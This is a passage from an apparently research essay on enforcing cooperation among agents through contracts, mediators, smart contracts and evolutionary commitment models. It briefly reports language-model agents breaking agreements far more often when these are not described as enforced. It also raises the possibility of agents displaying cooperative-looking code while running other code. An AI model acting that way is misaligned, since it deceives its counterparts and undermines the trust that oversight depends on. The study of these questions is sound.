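In the fishing game, groups of five could catch at most 600 tons over 12 months when the growth rate was fixed at 2. On average across contract types, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the fishery going about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced contracts lowered it by 28 tons when the growth rate was fixed and made no clear difference when it varied.

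Incompleteness can't explain why enforced contracts failed when the growth rate was fixed, because an ideal contract, in which each agent takes 10 tons a month, is easy to write in that case. The agents set limits far below that and rarely raised them. When a contract was provably wasteful, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. The theorem is about rules that nobody could write, while these results are evidence about these models' ability to write rules, which may improve.

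### Does the theorem reach a mediator?

A mediator doesn't need a list of future contingencies. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator receives its members' observations at every step and then chooses their actions. In Huang and colleagues' terms, it can put any two states that its members can tell apart into different cells. A mediator for the lake could take 33 tons in a poor month and 60 in a good one, if somebody could observe the growth rate in time. The argument from indescribable states therefore has little force against a mediator that receives its members' observations.

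It applies again if the mediator doesn't control everything that matters. Huang and colleagues' experiment includes a simple mediator, a tool that enforced contracts can use to replace an agent's action with the agreed one. The models' contracts used this tool more than any other, but it doesn't change the agent's effort. In the example above, a mediator that controls only cooperation can reach a total of 19, while one that also controls effort can reach 20.

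Members may also have information they don't want to share. Ivanov and colleagues feed each member's observations directly to the mediator, so nobody can misreport them. If members chose what to report, the mediator would need to give them a reason to be honest as well as a reason to join, as Guresti and colleagues try to do with their recommender mechanism.

Training reintroduces incompleteness in another form, because a trained mediator outputs an action in every state, but the action may be a poor one in states unlike those in its training. These gaps are harder to see than the gaps in a written contract. No experiment has tested a trained mediator on states missing from its training.

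Even a mediator with full information and control may not achieve the highest total payoff, because agents can refuse to use it. This caused the loss in the game with the Sacrifice action, and a fuller description of the game would not have prevented it.

### Agents who sign and then defect

A mediator plays for its members, so they can't sign up and then cheat. Most promises are weaker than that. Evolutionary game theorists study these weaker promises in populations where agents use strategies from a fixed menu, including dishonest ones. Agents can copy others who earn more, and they occasionally switch strategies at random. They don't reason or invent new strategies, but any strategy on the menu that exploits honest agents has a chance to spread.

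*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) gives 100 agents the option of leaving the game. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If either player leaves, both get an exit payoff between 0 and 1. Before playing, each agent accepts or rejects a joint commitment. The commitment forms only if both accept, and each then pays a fee. A strategy specifies whether to accept, what to do if the commitment forms and what to do if it doesn't. Agents can cooperate, defect or leave in either case, so there are 18 strategies.

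The option to leave made agents more willing to accept the commitment, but they rarely cooperated afterwards. With even a small fee, cooperation fell almost to zero and most agents left the game. Agents who accepted and then left lost only the fee, and leaving was safer than trusting a partner.

Song and Han then added an outside institution that, under a strict rule, rewards only agents who commit and then cooperate. With an exit payoff of 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to make cooperation widespread, even when the fee was high. An agent gains 1 by defecting on a commitment, whatever its partner does, so a reward below 1 doesn't make cooperating the better choice for a committed agent. It probably works because agents who sign and defect do badly against each other. They pay the fee and then get 0, while agents who refuse to sign avoid the fee. Once the agents who refuse have displaced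 those who sign and defect, agents who cooperate only under a commitment can spread.

A flexible rule also rewards committed agents who leave. Cooperation was lower under this rule because an agent could sign, leave at once and collect both the exit payoff and the reward. But when the exit payoff was high and the reward budget small, the flexible rule gave higher social welfare because leaving was worth more. High fees could make welfare negative under either rule even when most agents cooperated, so a high rate of cooperation doesn't guarantee that an arrangement is worthwhile.

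### Who pays for the arrangement?

A fee can also discourage agents from committing to a mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma with commitment as a third action, an agent loses nothing by committing alone if there is no fee. If it must pay a fee $f$ regardless of what the other agent does, committing is better than defecting only when $2q>f$, where $q$ is the probability that the other agent commits. With a fee of 0.5, a learner has no reason to commit unless more than a quarter of its potential partners already do. Charging the fee only when both agents commit, as Song and Han do, removes this obstacle.

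*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) also has a third party arrange the deals. Two firms choose between a more and a less profitable technology, and their combined earnings are highest when they choose different ones. This is a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but a firm can still commit in bad faith. In one version, each firm earns 2 if both choose the better technology. If they choose different ones, the firm with the better technology earns 5 and the other earns 1. A joint commitment requires the firm with the better technology to compensate the other, which leaves each with 3, or 2.5 after its share of the fee for arranging the deal. A firm that signs, takes the better technology and doesn't pay the compensation earns 4.5 and leaves its partner with 0.5.

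Ogbo and colleagues gave an institution a limited budget to prevent this. Rewarding firms that kept the deal produced more coordination than punishing those that broke it, at every budget they tried. They also varied how much of the budget went to firms just for signing. In the version above, coordination fell almost to zero as this share of the reward budget grew, which is unsurprising because firms that planned to break the deal got that money too. Ogbo and colleagues still conclude that an institution should weigh both participation and compliance when dividing its budget.

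In both models, the agents that commit split the fee, so none of them can wait for somebody else to pay it. Suppose instead that a mediator is worth 2 to each of two agents and costs 0.5, which either could pay alone. Each would rather the other paid. If they can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each pays with probability 0.75, and 1 time in 16 neither does. With ten agents, the chance that nobody pays rises to about 21%. Free-riding on the fee is still a milder problem than the original dilemma, because an agent that expects nobody else to pay gains by paying.

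### Promises that nobody enforces

Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, remove enforcement altogether. Agents can signal that they intend to cooperate, but the signal costs nothing and binds nobody. There are four strategies:

- unconditional cooperators signal and cooperate;
- conditional cooperators signal, and cooperate only with partners who also signal;
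- plain defectors stay silent and defect;
- strategic defectors signal and then defect.

Conditional cooperators and strategic defectors also pay a small cost for the extra thought their strategies require.

When any agent could meet any other, the signals could not sustain cooperation unless agents barely responded to differences in payoff. Strategic defectors took over unless thinking reduced an agent's payoff, in which case plain defectors did. When 40,000 agents occupied a grid and dealt only with their four neighbours, conditional cooperators could form clusters and replace plain defectors. Unconditional cooperators then replaced the conditional cooperators because they avoided the payoff lost to thinking, and plain defectors replaced the unconditional cooperators. This cycle kept some cooperation going.

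The payoff lost to thinking helped cooperation because strategic defectors lost it too. In one set of runs, a defector gained 0.2 by exploiting a cooperator, and strategic defectors dominated when thinking did not reduce payoffs. When thinking reduced payoffs by between about 0.16 and 0.26, strategic defectors died out, and both kinds of cooperator survived alongside plain defectors. Above that range, conditional cooperators lost too much payoff to thinking, and plain defection took over. Unenforced promises can therefore support cooperation among neighbours, but only under fairly specific conditions and never completely. These results give no reason to rely on such promises between strangers who meet once.

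Reputation may make agents more likely to keep their promises. Song and Han cite Krellner and Han's *Words are not wind* (2025), which argues that public joint commitments combined with reputation can solve the prisoner's dilemma. A public promise would give observers a clear standard for judging later behaviour. CoopEval's agents lacked that standard when they had only a record of past moves.

### What an enforcer has to control

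Besides having a good policy, a mediator has to control every action that could undo the agreement and know which agents have committed. If an agent could commit under one name and act under another, it would get the benefits of membership while still free-riding.

The mediator's members must also be unable to change its policy once an agent has refused to join. In the three-agent public goods game, the two remaining members would earn more if the mediator cooperated anyway. If they could tell it to do so, the third agent would foresee this and refuse to join. Maskin and Tirole's argument also depends on ruling out renegotiation.

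Belief in enforcement matters as well as enforcement itself. Huang and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast identical agreements and changed only whether the prompt described them as enforced. In two-player games, the model broke the agreement 4% of the time with that description and 27% without it. In the fishing game, the figures were 51% and 85%.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that cryptography could replace a trusted mediator. The usual candidate is a smart contract, a program that many computers run and check so that no single operator can alter it or ignore its results. Agents therefore don't need to trust an operator, and if nobody can amend the contract, they can't renegotiate it. A smart contract can also hold deposits and make several promises take effect together or not at all. But it can act only through the accounts and permissions that agents give it, and it depends on someone to report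 what happens elsewhere.

Where a program can't control an action, it can confiscate a deposit from an agent that misbehaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains an agent 5, so if the program detects defection half the time, the deposit has to exceed 10 to deter it. If the program never detects low effort, no deposit is large enough. Huang and colleagues prove that a gap remains under these two conditions, so decentralised enforcement changes whom the agents have to trust, but the theorem still applies.

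Code can also misstate an agreement, as in one of the enforced fishing contracts that Huang and colleagues print. The agents agreed that anyone who exceeded the limit would forfeit their catch for the next two months. The program sets a counter to two when it detects a violation but reduces it at the end of the same month, so the offender forfeits the catch for only one later month. An error like this would be permanent if nobody could amend the contract. Huang and colleagues did not measure how faithfully the code matched the agreements, though their impression was that models translate them well.

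Agents could instead enforce bargains themselves by reading each other's programs, as in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself won't cooperate if the other program's text differs even trivially. FairBot, a more flexible program, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and a theorem in mathematical logic implies that two FairBots will cooperate. But no general procedure can work out how every possible program will behave. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as an approximate reader that takes the opponent's code and writes a program in response. The paper tests this in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where agents have little to gain from deceit. In a social dilemma, an agent might write code that only looks cooperative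 to the reader, or display one program and run another.

### Refusing together

The IC and E constraints deter agents from deviating alone, whereas a strong mediated equilibrium would also deter groups from deviating together. In the public goods game with ten agents and a multiplier of 2, for example, a pair might profit by refusing to commit. If the mediator then contributes for the other eight with probability $p$, each refuser expects $1.6p$. Each would earn 1 by committing, so the pair gains if $p$ is above 0.625. The E constraint doesn't rule this out because it averages over coalitions. A mediator could satisfy it by contributing rarely when nine agents commit and often when eight do.

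The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents, but ten agents form only 45 pairs and 25 form 300. In a symmetric game, one pair can represent them all. An experimenter could freeze the trained mediator, train two agents on their combined reward and see whether they learn to refuse together. This wouldn't rule out joint refusal by larger groups, but those are also harder to organise. In this game, the all-or-nothing mediator would deter groups of any size.

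A majority can also use a binding rule to exploit the minority. In Huang and colleagues' fishing game, a rule takes effect when three of the five agents vote for it, and it binds the other two as well. Three agents could therefore vote themselves most of the catch. Requiring everyone's consent prevents this but lets any one agent block a good rule.

### Committing to threats

An agent that can bind itself can also use commitment to demand more than a fair share. If one player in the prisoner's dilemma visibly commits first, it can extort the other in one round, something Weis and colleagues' agents learned to do over many. Under the terms of the earlier example, if the second player gives in, it gets 0.6 and the first gets 3. If the second player defects, it gets 0. If both players make such demands and neither gives in, both get 0.

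The second player can respond by refusing unfair terms some of the time. If it accepts this demand with probability below 2/3, the first player expects less than 2 and would have done better to offer equal terms. The second player gives up 0.6 each time it refuses, and refusing deters only players who anticipate it. An agent that has already bound itself without considering the response will carry out its threat anyway.

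A designer can do more by limiting what happens after a refusal. In the Markov Commitment Game, a refusal returns everyone to the original game, so nobody can use the agreement to make a refuser worse off. Similarly, if one agent refuses a mediator, the mediator could play for the others as they would have played in an equilibrium without it. By the definition of an equilibrium, the refuser can then still get its equilibrium payoff, but no more. This is enough to deter any single agent from refusing an arrangement that leaves every agent better off than in that equilibrium. A mediator needs harsher threats only to make an agent accept an arrangement that leaves it worse off.
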